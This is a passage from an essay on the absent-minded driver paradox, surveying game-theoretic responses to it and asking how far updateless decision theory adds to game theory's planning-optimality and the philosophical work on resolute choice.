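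The two-agent game has a further equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who exits comes first and they get 0. The other half they get home and receive 4, so they average 2, which is more than any strategy gives the real driver. Piccione and Rubinstein took this as a sign that Gilboa had described a different situation. Gilboa required both agents to behave alike, which rules out this equilibrium, but the reason for that requirement is that the two agents are really one man, and the two-agent game was supposed to work without assuming this. Piccione and Rubinstein also doubted that anybody would think about the drive as two selves, equally likely to go first, each treating the other's behavior as fixed.

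Milano and Perea make the same objection to Aumann, Hart and Perry. The two agents are time-slices of one person with the same reasoning abilities, so if one had chosen differently, it is natural to think the other would have too.

Milano and Perea remove the double visit without dividing the driver. In the first of their two models, he might be inattentive at neither exit, at the first only, at the second only, or at both. When he is inattentive, he drives past the exit whatever he planned, and forgets it. If he plans to continue, he gets 1. If he plans to leave, he gets home (4) when he misses only the first exit, reaches the motel (1) when he misses both, and otherwise gets 0, for an expected 4P(first only) + P(both). Noticing an exit tells him that he isn't inattentive at both. Both plans lead to the motel in that case, so ruling it out can't change which plan is better, and he prefers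 the same plan on the road as he did in the bar. Milano and Perea admit that their model reformulates the problem. In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, the driver pays full attention at every intersection and forgets it afterwards.

### Revising only part of the plan

In Battigalli's account, the player controls more than her present act but less than the whole rest of the trip. She can change her act at the present information set, this time only, and her behaviour at any later set that her original plan would never have reached. Everything else stays as planned. He calls a strategy constrained time consistent if no such revision looks better to her at any set she reaches.

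Battigalli draws the line there because he sees a plan as partly a set of instructions and partly a way to coordinate what the player believes at different moments. As he argued about Example 2, if she reaches an information set that the plan was going to reach, she won't notice an earlier change of mind. If she reaches one that the plan ruled out, she knows that something has changed and can at least hope to guess the new plan.

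His example adds a first step to the forgetful card game. The player can take 3 immediately or enter. If she enters, chance moves left or right with equal probability, and she sees which. She can then leave with 2, or go on, forget the move and guess it. A correct guess is worth 5 after left and 6 after right, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The best plan is to enter, leave after left, and go on after right and guess "right", for an expected payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4.

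When she sees left, going on and guessing left would bring her 5. But the plan has her reach the guess in the other branch, so she can't revise what she will guess, and she leaves with 2 as planned. Battigalli finds this especially clear when the "player" is a team, as when von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the two partners at bridge as one forgetful player. If a second team member makes the guess, he will take the first member's going on as a signal that chance moved right.

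Taking 3 at once can be action-optimal, but it fails Battigalli's test. Under action-optimality, a player who expects to leave after either move if she enters compares 3 with 2 and takes the 3. Under Battigalli's rule she may also revise everything beyond the first step, because her plan reaches none of it, so she finds the plan worth 4. He proves that every optimal strategy passes his test and that every strategy that passes is action-optimal. But the mirror-image plan, which is to enter, go on after left, leave after right and guess left, also passes. It is worth only 3.5, and she can't improve on it by changing one step at a time. The freedom to revise unreached steps makes no difference for the driver, since he has only one information set and always reaches it.

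Piccione and Rubinstein accepted that this was the right concept for a team whose members have trouble communicating. They meant their story of the field officer and the artillery to show that the concept doesn't apply to every forgetful person.

Joseph Halpern restricted when the driver can revise his plan. In his version, the driver makes a plan in the bar and may replan only when he first reaches the information set. When he replans, he therefore believes he is at the first intersection. The whole problem is still ahead of him, so he repeats the calculation he made in the bar and gets 2/3 again. Halpern showed that, under this assumption about beliefs, optimality and time consistency coincide throughout a class of problems that includes the driver's.

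Piccione and Rubinstein found the assumption hard to make sense of. Perhaps the driver reasons that if he wants to change the plan, he must be at the first intersection, because otherwise he would have changed it already. But then he should also draw a conclusion from not wanting to change it, since he may have confirmed the same plan one intersection ago. They could have added that in Halpern's version he always confirms it. Milano and Perea make a similar complaint about the later paper by Halpern and Pass, where the player again assigns probability only to the earliest points in an information set. The point of the story was that the driver doesn't know which exit he sees. Halpern's rule makes sense for a player whose notebook opens only once, on her first visit, but then the game tree should include the notebook.

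### Why the trip seems worth more once it has begun

*On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (1997), by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, deals only with why the trip's expected value rises from 4/3 to 8/5 when the driver reaches an intersection that he was certain to reach. This rise needs explaining even if the driver never considers changing his strategy.

They described what the driver is uncertain about as a set of pairs, each consisting of a complete path through the tree and a point on that path where he might now be. He has five such pairs: one for the path that leaves at the first exit and two each for the paths that end at home and at the motel. He must then divide the probability among them. With *p* = 2/3, the three paths have probabilities 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9.

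The frequency rule assigns each pair the full probability of its path, then rescales these values to sum to one. Their total before rescaling is 1/3 + 2 × 2/9 + 2 × 4/9 = 5/3, so each of the two "home" pairs gets 2/15 and each of the two "motel" pairs gets 4/15. The expected payoff is 4 × 4/15 + 1 × 8/15 = 8/5. The path rule leaves it at 4/3. The frequency rule gives a higher figure because it counts a trip once for each intersection on it, and every trip with a nonzero payoff has two.

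Aumann and colleagues explained the same change using their passenger, who has no control over the car. They say that being in the bar is like being at the first intersection for sure, while at an intersection she might be at the second, where the prospects are better. They also showed that the change can happen without absentmindedness. In their other example, one of three equally likely routes passes through two different information sets, and each of the other routes passes through only one of them. The chance of being on the route through both is 1/3 at the start, but 1/2 at whichever set the passenger reaches, because she can't remember whether she has been through the other. A ticket that pays $100 on that route is worth $33⅓ before the trip and is certain to be worth $50 later.

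None of this settles what the driver should do, but it does remove one reason for alarm. The 4/3 figure is an average over trips and the 8/5 figure is an average over intersections, so we should expect them to differ.

### Letting the next intersection change too

Two of the commentators saw some merit in departing from the plan. Barton Lipman described a driver who assumes that he will follow whatever strategy he now picks, both here and at any later intersection. This driver continues with probability 4/9, which is the time-consistent strategy. Lipman argued more broadly that there is no one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall perceives his situation. Ken Binmore thought that the right way to proceed would stay mysterious until there were satisfactory models of players as algorithms. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with both and added that decision theory and game theory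 can't give sharp answers here.

4/9 is hard to fault as a description of how some forgetful driver might think, but it is poor advice because it averages less per trip than the plan. Its reasoning also has a gap, since Lipman's driver supposes that a new *p* would carry over to the next intersection, yet still believes he used the old one at the previous intersection. If the same reasoning would lead him to *p* at every intersection, then his belief about where he is should change along with *p*. Milano and Perea let it do so in their second model, which keeps the original story.

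| What the driver lets vary when he considers another *p* | Resulting *p* | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| His act at this intersection | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| This act and any later one | 4/9 | about 1.19 |
| This act, any later one, and his belief about where he is | about 0.53 | about 1.28 |

To get the last row, put *q* = *p* in Aumann, Hart and Perry's payoff. It becomes

(8*p* − 6*p*²) / (1 + *p*)

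Setting the derivative to zero gives (8 − 12*p*)(1 + *p*) = 8*p* − 6*p*², which simplifies to 3*p*² + 6*p* − 4 = 0. The positive solution is *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. From an intersection, this value of *p* appears to be worth about 1.67, compared with 1.60 for the plan.

A comment under Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* derives the same formula and explains why maximising it is wrong. The formula counts a trip through both intersections twice, although the driver receives only one payoff for it. It would be right for a bet that someone offered the driver separately at every intersection.

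The algebra shows how the double counting leads to a worse choice. The numerator is 2 × (4*p* − 3*p*²), twice the value of the trip from the bar, because every trip that pays anything passes both intersections. The denominator, 1 + *p*, is the expected number of intersections the driver reaches. He is therefore maximising his average payoff per intersection, which he can raise by reaching fewer of them. Lowering *p* from 2/3 to 0.53 raises this average by cutting the number of intersections per trip from about 1.67 to 1.53, but it also cuts the payoff per trip from 1.33 to 1.28. Aumann, Hart and Perry divide by a similar number, but theirs depends on *q*, which stays fixed while the driver chooses *p*, so it can't affect which *p* is best.

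A defender of 0.53 can say that a rational person maximises expected payoff given her evidence, and that 0.53 comes from doing so. That is good advice in ordinary problems because her choice doesn't affect how many times she faces the question, but the driver's choice does affect this. A driver who keeps to the plan ends up with more money, though that doesn't establish what rationality requires.

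Milano and Perea also argue that only their solution protects the driver from bets that guarantee a loss. But their theorem's condition is that his odds of getting past the first exit double when he sees an intersection, and a driver who keeps to 2/3 can meet it. By the frequency rule, his odds go from 2 to 1 in the bar to 4 to 1 on the road. The theorem therefore does not determine which *p* to use. Milano and Perea get 0.53 only by also requiring that the strategy look best at an intersection, which is the point in dispute.

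Schwarz remarks that someone could charge a driver to switch coins if he changes his mind on the road. In the bar, the driver would pay a little to exchange a 0.53 coin for a 2/3 coin, and at an intersection he would pay a little to change back. If he foresees the second payment, he can refuse the first, but then he doesn't get the better coin.

Milano and Perea accept something close to this. They say that if the driver commits to 2/3, he will regret it at an intersection, and if he commits to 0.53, he chooses badly by his own judgment in the bar. They conclude that he can't rationally commit at all. If somebody forces him to choose in advance and stops him from changing, he is more like a passenger than a driver, and he ought to choose 2/3.

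They also explain why the driver in the bar need not defer to his later self. Under a principle known as Reflection, a person should match her present beliefs to the ones she expects to hold later. The principle can fail when she won't be able to tell that the later time has arrived, and the driver can't tell when he is at the first intersection. This seems right, and it weakens the case for 0.53. If the driver in the bar need not adopt the beliefs he will have on the road, he has little reason to think 2/3 a worse plan just because it will look worse to him there.

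Wlodek Rabinowicz had considered the same formula twenty years earlier, in the appendix to *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). He agreed that the driver's evaluation of his strategies changes on the road because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change all along. At an intersection, the driver may no longer be able to carry out the whole strategy, since he may already have carried out part of it. But Rabinowicz thought the driver only appeared to be in danger of abandoning the plan, and he reached a diagnosis close to that of Aumann, Hart and Perry.

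Schwarz traces the split to a disagreement about decision theory. An evidential decision theorist lets the choice at the other intersection vary with the choice at this one, because choosing a coin here is excellent evidence of choosing it there. This gives 0.53 with the frequency rule and 2/3, the same as the plan, with the path rule applied throughout. A causal decision theorist can hold the choice at the other intersection fixed, because choosing a coin here doesn't obviously cause the same choice there. This leads to Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation.

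Causal and evidential reasoning differ more sharply when the driver has no coin. Milano and Perea describe a later paper in which Schwarz finds that causal reasoning leaves the driver unstable. Each act looks worse the more confident he is that he will choose it, and he may settle into indecision. Evidential reasoning favors continuing, because exiting would be near-certain evidence that he is at the first intersection and about to get 0, whereas continuing would take him to the motel for 1.

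## The case that game theory already had it

The economists who answered Piccione and Rubinstein agreed about which strategy is best when the driver plans in the bar, though they disagreed about what he may do on the road. None of them needed a new theory to find that strategy. The claim that game theory already had updatelessness starts from this agreement. Game theorists had long defined policies the way updateless decision theory does and evaluated them from the start of the game. They also knew that choosing acts one at a time can give a worse result than choosing a whole policy.

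Piccione and Rubinstein took their formal model from a 1994 textbook by Martin Osborne and Rubinstein. In that model, a strategy is a function from information sets to acts, and its value doesn't depend on what the player will believe at a later information set. The driver in the bar therefore never needs the much-disputed figure of 3/5.

The vocabulary of updateless decision theory translates almost term by term:

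| Game theory | Updateless decision theory |
|---|---|
| Information set | An input, meaning everything the agent remembers and observes |
| Two decision points in one information set | Two places where the agent's program runs on the same input |
| Pure strategy | A mapping from inputs to outputs |
| Probabilities of the chance moves | The agent's prior |
| Planning-optimal strategy | The mapping the agent picks before it uses its input |

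Everything in the left-hand column was standard long before 2009.

### One player made of many people

Game theorists were thinking about groups from the beginning. This weakens a possible objection that the resemblance is only formal because game theorists had forgetful people in mind, whereas updateless decision theory deals with copies, simulations and agents in branches that never happened.

According to Battigalli, von Neumann and Morgenstern argued in their 1944 book that a team whose members have the same interests and communicate imperfectly is best modelled as a single forgetful player. In bridge, for example, North and South share a score but see different cards. If they are modelled as one player instead of two, that player knows North's cards when North bids and has forgotten them when South bids a moment later. The partnership's system of conventional signals is then part of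 that player's strategy.

Reinhard Selten went further in 1975, holding that game theory is about absolutely rational players with unlimited memories, so a game must have perfect recall if "the players are individuals rather than teams". Isbell's 1957 reading, in which an organisation gives instructions to agents who act on different occasions, fits well with Selten's view that imperfect recall makes sense only for teams. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the collection of these instructions is equivalent to a strategy.

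Teachers of game theory still explain imperfect recall this way. In their course slides *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham ask students to imagine a player who sends two proxies to the game with the same strategy. When a proxy arrives, he doesn't know whether the other has already been there. In their example, the player gets 1 if both proxies choose L and 100 if the first chooses L and the second R. If the first chooses R, an opponent moves, and her better reply gives the player 2.

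If the player tosses a coin once and gives both proxies the same definite order, they can never choose differently, so the 100 is out of reach and the best he can do is 2. If instead each proxy chooses L with probability *q*, independently of the other, the player expects

*q*² + 100*q*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 98*q* − 99*q*²

which is highest at *q* = 49/99, where it is worth about 26. Replace the proxies with two runs of one program and this is a problem that could have appeared on LessWrong.

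The team reading matters because it doesn't imply that the agent has a defect. Neither bridge partner has a bad memory, but one has to make a decision while the other holds relevant information. An agent whose copies see different things is in the same position.

### A game tree for updateless decision theory

In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, LessWrong member cousin_it (February 2014) proposed that many of the problems updateless decision theory was meant to solve are one-player game trees with chance moves and information sets. The solution of such a tree is the behavioural strategy with the highest expected utility. The post then goes through five problems.

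The first example is the absentminded driver, which is already a game theory problem. The answer is *p* = 2/3, and cousin_it finds it strange that some people don't agree that the best strategy is the best.

The next problem comes from another member, Psy-Kosh. A coin toss determines how many people in a group decide on the group's behalf, so anyone who becomes a decider learns something about the coin. If the deciders act on that evidence, they reach a different answer from the one they would all have agreed on beforehand. cousin_it treats the whole group as a single player, puts the members' decision points one after another in a tree, and sorts these points into information sets. The resulting tree is complicated, but its best strategy agrees with updateless decision theory. As with the driver in the bar, the calculation uses only the probabilities of whole paths, not "anthropic" probabilities,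 which are the probabilities a person gives to being a particular member of the group.

The third problem involves two copies of an agent that have to choose different options, and treating them as one player works here too. In the fourth, counterfactual mugging, the tree needs an extra decision point for Omega's simulation of the agent. With that point added, paying is the best strategy. The model cannot handle the fifth, Agent Simulates Predictor, because the problem depends on uncertainty about the result of a computation.

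cousin_it adds that it would be easy to write a computer program that solves such trees, though this wouldn't have much scientific value, because game trees of this kind are "a well known idea". That is a notable thing for a contributor to the theory to say. On this account, four of the five standard problems needed no new solution concept.

They did need somebody to draw the tree, however, and drawing it is part of solving the problem. The post groups decision points "in the natural way", which is easy for two copies of one program. It is harder to say whether a simulation inside a predictor is a decision point for the agent, and cousin_it reports that people disagreed about this. A game theorist takes the tree as given. The model shows that game theory gives the updateless answer once the tree is right, but it doesn't show that a game theorist would have drawn that tree.

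The comments under the post contain a smaller piece of evidence. Scott Garrabrant, another LessWrong member, noticed that the model gives different answers depending on how the player may randomise. In his example, which has the same structure as the patient with the two tablets, two identical copies of a person face identical situations and win only if they choose differently. They always lose if they are bound to choose alike, but can win half the time if each randomises independently.

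A commenter called badger replied that game theorists call these mixed and behavioural strategies, and that by Kuhn's theorem the two are equivalent exactly when the player has perfect recall. cousin_it edited the post to say that it assumed behavioural strategies. Garrabrant still thought the choice between them was an empirical matter. Suppose Omega puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts a deterministic program will not pick. The program can't win without an outside source of randomness. Kuhn's theorem doesn't determine what kind of agent one is dealing with, but game theorists had drawn the distinction Garrabrant wanted sixty years earlier.

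### Choosing acts one at a time

The most detailed parallel concerns a mistake. Updateless decision theory originally chose an output for the input at hand rather than a whole policy. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the consequences of an output include what Wei Dai called logical consequences. If another program always produces the same output as the agent when given the same input, the agent's choice of output also settles the other program's output for that input.

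In 2010, Wei Dai found a problem that this method could not solve. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

The copies run the same program on different inputs, so the guarantee of equal outputs for equal inputs doesn't determine how their choices are related. The algorithm has to assume a relationship. If it assumes that copy 2 chooses A whenever copy 1 does, then by symmetry they also match when copy 1 chooses B, so the algorithm expects nothing from either option and has no way to get the money. If it assumes instead that the copies will choose differently, A and B both seem to bring $10, so the algorithm is indifferent and may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get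 nothing.

Wei Dai's repair makes the algorithm choose a whole mapping from copy numbers to choices before it uses its input. There are four mappings: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two pay each copy $10. The algorithm picks one of those two by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and only then looks up the choice for its own number. Both copies pick the same mapping, so they choose differently and get the money.

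He explained that he had been tacitly assuming that choosing the best act for each input would produce the best overall policy. Game theorists had a name for that assumption and knew when it was safe. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the "no single improvement" property: a strategy is optimal if the player, at any information set she reaches, cannot do better by changing only the act prescribed there. The property holds under perfect recall, so in that case solving a problem piece by piece works as well as solving it as a whole.

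Their Example 3 shows that it can fail without perfect recall. A player chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses *l* or *r*. The best strategy is R followed by *r*, but a player who plans L followed by *l* does worse if she changes only one of the two choices. She has to change both to reach the better pair. With perfect recall, if she started with R, she would remember that and choose *r*. Anticipating this, she would start with R.

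Wei Dai's problem has the same tree if the copies are put in sequence, so that copy 1 chooses A or B and copy 2 then chooses without knowing what copy 1 did. Treated as one player, the copies choose, forget and choose again. Only the payoffs differ, but they change how choosing each act separately goes wrong. The player in Example 3 holds her other act fixed and settles on an inferior pair of acts. The original algorithm tries to infer the other copy's act from its own instead of holding it fixed, and it can end up with two As, even though either copy could then earn both of them $10 by switching to B.

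The two cases become alike if the payoffs are changed slightly, so that each copy gets $10 when copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but only $5 when they do the reverse. No single change then improves on the $5 arrangement, just as none improves on L followed by *l*, and an agent has to compare whole mappings to see that the $5 arrangement is inferior.

In a further case, from later discussion on LessWrong, game theory solves a problem that the original theory may not. An experimenter tells each of two people in separate rooms which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. Both people win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better by $400 if the other person obeys and by $100 if not, so even the act-by-act method of game theory solves this easily. But suppose the original algorithm can use only consequences it can prove. When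 told to press button 1, it evaluates what would happen if everyone who hears "button 1" obeys. It can't prove a particular payoff, because the other person may have heard "button 2". The 2010 revision handles this easily, since "everyone obeys" is one of the mappings it evaluates.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had built a theory of teams in which the same difference is central. They define a team as a group whose members share one payoff but know different things, and its rule tells each member what to do given what he learns. Under the best rule, no member can raise the payoff by changing only his own part, but this can also be true of a rule that isn't the best. The difference disappears if the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the members' acts. Such a payoff is like a rounded hill with one summit, where a walker who can't climb by stepping north, south, east or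 west must be at the top. The difference reappears when the members choose between separate options like A and B, as Wei Dai's copies do.

So economists already understood the fault that Wei Dai found in 2010, and they already had his remedy, which was to optimise the whole rule. His version also has the same limits as theirs. He called it straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and are a team, meaning that they share preferences. He thought the general case, with different programs and different preferences, might have no solution of this sort.

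### Having the plan and acting on it

The obvious objection is that defining the best strategy doesn't establish that a player should follow it. Game theorists could compute the driver's optimal probability, 2/3, but several of them still argued in 1997 about whether he should use it.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz has two terms for the difference. A plan is rationally choosable if a person could rationally settle on it in advance, being sure that she would follow it. It is rationally implementable if she could rationally do what it says at each point where she has to choose. Planning-optimality makes a plan choosable. Updateless decision theory adds a further claim, that the plan is also the right thing to act on when the moment comes.

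Piccione and Rubinstein's remark that commitment to the planning-optimal strategy is "obviously the normative rule of behavior" is weaker evidence for this further claim than it seems, because it is about commitment and they left the paradox itself unresolved. They also note that an information set can be understood either as a point where the player makes a decision or only as a point where she carries out a strategy she has already chosen. If the driver is only carrying out his strategy at the intersections, he has nothing to decide there and the plan stands. But if he makes a decision there, the remark doesn't specify what he should do. An updateless agent does decide at the intersection, by asking what the best plan was.

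Later writers on imperfect recall haven't simply told players to look up the plan either. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) say that in many games of imperfect recall it is hard to make sense of the idea that a player controls her future acts. They take the test of action-optimality from Piccione and Rubinstein.

The defender of game theory has a good answer for teams, though. Take a member who acts once, after learning some fact *x*. The value of the team's rule is a sum over the facts he might learn, where each term is the probability of learning that fact times the team's expected payoff given that fact. If his act after learning *x* affects only the term for *x*, the best rule must already assign him the best act for that term, given that his colleagues follow their own parts. So if he learns *x*, updates his beliefs in the ordinary way, and works out what to do, he will reach the act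 the rule assigns.

In the forgetful card game, a player who sees a red card and expects to name black later, as planned, gets nothing by going on and 2 by stopping. She follows the plan because stopping is the best thing for her to do now. Action-optimality requires this of a strategy, and Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every planning-optimal strategy meets the requirement. On this point, then, game theory had both a definition of the plan and a reason to act on it.

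But the reason works only for someone who already has the right plan. Suppose the card player starts with a different one: go on after red, stop after black, and name red. This plan is worth 1.5 instead of 3, but it also passes the test. If she sees red, going on brings her 3. If she sees black, she gets nothing whether she stops or goes on and names red. A player who checks only her present act has no reason to leave this plan, and a player without a plan can't use the test to choose between the two plans.

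Battigalli thought that one person could sometimes do better here than two colleagues. In one of his examples, a first agent can end the game or make either of two moves that a second agent can't tell apart. The first agent may end the game for fear that the second will guess wrong, even though a better outcome is available. Battigalli suggests that if one plan is best, it may stand out for that reason, so both agents expect it. If two plans tie for best, he still finds it plausible that two people would end the game, but somewhat less plausible that two "selves" of the same person would. Wei Dai's copies face this kind of tie and coordinate because they run the same program and break the tie by the same rule, which makes precise what Battigalli left to intuition.

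The team argument also assumed that a member's act after learning *x* affects only what happens when *x* is true. That assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, because the agent is asked to pay after seeing tails and the only gain from paying comes on heads. The principle that Piccione and Rubinstein offered for sticking to a plan applies to the driver because he learns nothing on the way, but it allows a person to reconsider when her information changes. An updateless agent sticks to the plan even then. In 1957, a game theorist could have included "pay on tails" in a strategy and valued it correctly, but still have told an agent who saw tails to keep his $100.

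## The case that the decision-theoretic framing adds something

Wei Dai conceded in his 2009 post on the driver that updateless decision theory is "essentially equivalent to planning-optimality" in problems like this one, so its answer of 2/3 is no improvement on the one game theorists already had. But he was puzzled that Aumann, Hart and Perry, who knew the best plan, built a second, more complicated standard for how the driver should reason at the intersections. He didn't see why they hadn't told the driver to remember the plan, or work it out again each time, and then carry it out.

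### Working out the plan again

Wei Dai objected to action-optimality on several grounds. It uses the disputed probability of being at the first intersection. More than one strategy can satisfy it, and if the driver has no coin to randomize with, there may be no strategy that does.

Recomputing the plan avoids all of this. In Wei Dai's version, a program receives a random string at each intersection and chooses based on that input. It exits on a third of the possible strings, because this gives the highest average payoff for the whole trip across all the strings it might receive at the two intersections. The calculation doesn't use a probability of being at either intersection.

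Wei Dai then guessed at why Aumann and his coauthors had passed over this solution. It might be too obvious to publish, or too alien for the humans whose rationality they were studying. It also ignores the probability of being at the first intersection, which intuitively ought to matter. Aumann won a Nobel Prize for his work in game theory, so a standard that looks like game theory may have seemed more natural to him than it is. He and his coauthors were also solving a single puzzle, without a family of similar ones to compare it with, and they weren't thinking of an AI that could modify itself to use any decision theory.

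These are guesses about what three people were thinking, and the post has little evidence for them. The guess about the missing probability is at least believable, because people on LessWrong felt the same discomfort. One commenter complained that updateless decision theory gets the right answer without using the probability of being at the first intersection, which made it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. Another replied that this probability depends on how the driver decides, so he can calculate it only after deciding.

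The guess about a family of puzzles also has some merit. Yudkowsky classes the driver's problem with Newcomb's, and finds it noteworthy because the driver's poor memory correlates his two decisions without an outside predictor. Someone who starts from Newcomb's problem will look for one rule that covers both problems, whereas the 1997 papers were about forgetting.

### What the authors endorsed

A LessWrong commenter, Perplexed, later attacked the post as condescending and, more importantly, as a misreading. Perplexed argued that Aumann, Hart and Perry never abandoned the plan, and were saying that action-optimality is the right way to reason at the intersection if you insist on reasoning there. Perplexed thought game theorists had a good reason to insist, because Selten's concept of subgame perfection, as Perplexed described it, requires that a decision which seemed rational at the planning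 stage still seem rational at the action stage.

Perplexed first cited a footnote's observation that the driver's solution is a symmetric equilibrium of a game between "the driver at the current intersection" and "the driver at the other intersection". Wei Dai asked how that was an argument for recomputing the plan. Perplexed admitted that it wasn't one, but still thought the footnote was cool. If anything, the footnote supports Wei Dai's guess that the paper uses a method from its authors' own field.

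Perplexed's better evidence was the example with three exits, where the authors say that "there is no problem" if the driver chose the best plan in the bar. Perplexed read this as an extended argument for the plan. Wei Dai pointed to the end of the same passage, where a driver without a suitable plan is left with "some hard thinking to do". He asked why the thinking would be hard if the authors accepted working out the plan later, since the driver could do the calculation he should have done in the bar, which is easier than the one for the action stage.

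Wei Dai agreed that the passage endorses the planned act, but denied that it endorses using the planning calculation to decide once the driver is on the road. On his reading, the driver computes the plan at the start and remembers it, then at each intersection works out which acts are action-optimal and picks the one that matches the plan. Perplexed accepted that this was the paper's recommendation.

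Other statements by Aumann and colleagues fit that reading. Their note on the forgetful passenger says that the optimal decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage, which is Perplexed's point. But the abstract of *The Absent-Minded Driver* says that the considerations at the two stages "do differ", and they would not differ for a driver who only repeats the planning calculation.

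When the driver has a coin and remembers his plan, testing for action-optimality and recomputing the best plan both give 2/3, so they differ only in style. Wei Dai complained only that the action-optimality route was needlessly roundabout. But if the driver has no coin, no plan passes the action-optimality test, while recomputing the best plan tells him to continue. The two procedures can also disagree in the unusual trees that Board studied, where the best plan can fail the test.

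Perplexed suspected that recomputing would go wrong in richer problems, where the driver had already learned something and acted on it. Suppose he comes to a T-junction with a billboard showing the day's menu at his favourite restaurant. If he likes the menu he turns right, and otherwise he turns left towards a pizzeria. Each road then has two more intersections. All four look alike, and it is too cloudy for him to tell which road he is on.

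Perplexed gave no payoffs for this example, but it doesn't look like a counterexample. A plan for the whole trip specifies a turn for each menu and a probability of exiting at the four identical intersections. The inputs to that calculation don't change during the trip, so repeating it gives the same plan, provided the driver breaks ties the same way. Perplexed's worry applies to a driver who treats each intersection as a fresh start and plans only for what lies ahead. That driver's reasoning is closer to Piccione and Rubinstein's recalculation than to Wei Dai's proposal.

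### A program that can replace itself

The guess about self-modifying AI may be true of Aumann, Hart and Perry, but not of the whole 1997 debate. Twelve years before Wei Dai's post, Piccione and Rubinstein's test with the program included a self-modifying decision-maker. The driver types Y to accept the program's output or N to replace it, and the plan did badly.

The timing of the modification explains the result. An AI that could rewrite its own code in the bar would set the probability to 2/3 and keep it. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver reconsiders on the road, where replacing 2/3 with 1/3 looks like an improvement although it lowers his average payoff per trip. So the ability to modify itself doesn't make an agent updateless. If it judges each modification by its current beliefs, it may replace a good plan with a worse one.

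An updateless driver chooses what to type as part of his policy. Always typing Y is worth 4/3. Always typing N is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², where *p* is the replacement's probability of continuing, and this is never more than 4/3. So if he has to give a definite answer, he can type Y whatever the replacement is. An output of 2/3 failed Piccione and Rubinstein's test only because they judged the typing by its expected payoff at the intersection.

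(If he may also randomise over what he types, he can do slightly better than 4/3. When the replacement continues with probability 1/3, typing N one time in four averages 1.375. A program installed at the first intersection is still there at the second, so it works as a crude memory, and the driver wasn't supposed to have one.)

Wei Dai's guess was wrong about the debate as a whole, but his theory does answer a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein left open.

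### A plan that nobody made

Telling the driver to carry out his plan is easy if he made one in the bar. Updateless decision theory extends this instruction to agents that never had a planning stage. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent pays even though it had no chance to plan before the coin toss.

A commenter in the thread with Perplexed described the theory as handing the decision to an agent at the planning stage, or more accurately to a simulation of one. The planning stage is then a step in the agent's calculation and needn't be an event in its past. The commenter warned that this works less well with several agents, because the usual difficulties of the prisoner's dilemma return at the planning stage. Wei Dai agreed that his theory was "pretty much single-player for now".

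Aumann, Hart and Perry gave a driver without a plan no guidance beyond thinking hard, so updateless theory goes beyond them here. But philosophers had already covered some of this ground. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and later acts on it because she adopted it, even when she would otherwise prefer something else. David Gauthier had taken a similar approach to Newcomb's problem in 1989. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Gauthier for the idea of evaluating an act by what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point, and they allow that point to be hypothetical.

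Unlike the updateless agent, McClennen's agent has actually made a resolution, and this affects where the plan gets its authority. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that a person who acts on a past decision is still in rational control of what she does. The decision seems to have rational authority over her, rather than setting off a mechanism that later forces her to act. That is a plausible account of someone keeping to her own plan, but it doesn't apply to an agent in counterfactual mugging, who made no decision that could have such authority and whose reason to pay must therefore come from the merits of the policy alone.

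Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses in which an agent can bind herself. She may have extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan, or she may have enough willpower to carry out whatever she plans. A game theorist can represent the first kind of binding by adding branches to the tree. The second kind, Meacham argues, makes no difference to an agent who follows standard decision theory. If her plan agrees with the theory, she would have acted that way without the willpower, and if it doesn't, she can't carry it out and still follow the theory. A philosopher who wants resolute agents therefore has to change the theory itself rather than add willpower.

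Is it a fault in a decision theory if its followers do badly only because they can't bind themselves? In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested that it isn't, and Meacham calls this the Binding Principle. Their example has no predictor, and nobody in it forgets anything. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the second ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which costs her 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting this one makes her slightly better off, so she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would settle on some large finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. (She has no best plan, since one more piece would always be slightly better. Meacham lets an agent in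 this position choose any option that comes close enough to the upper limit.)

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. If he is right, we should judge a decision theory partly by how its followers fare when nothing binds them, which is how supporters of updatelessness already judge theories. His paper also discusses an alternative, cohesive decision theory, which participants in a LessWrong discussion have called basically the original updateless decision theory without its picture of the agent as an algorithm. The paper came out a year after Wei Dai's first posts, so it is better evidence of independent discovery than of priority. Gauthier and McClennen had argued two decades earlier that an agent should follow a good plan even when nothing binds it, so that claim was new mainly in comparison with game theory.

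### Good commitments and rational acts

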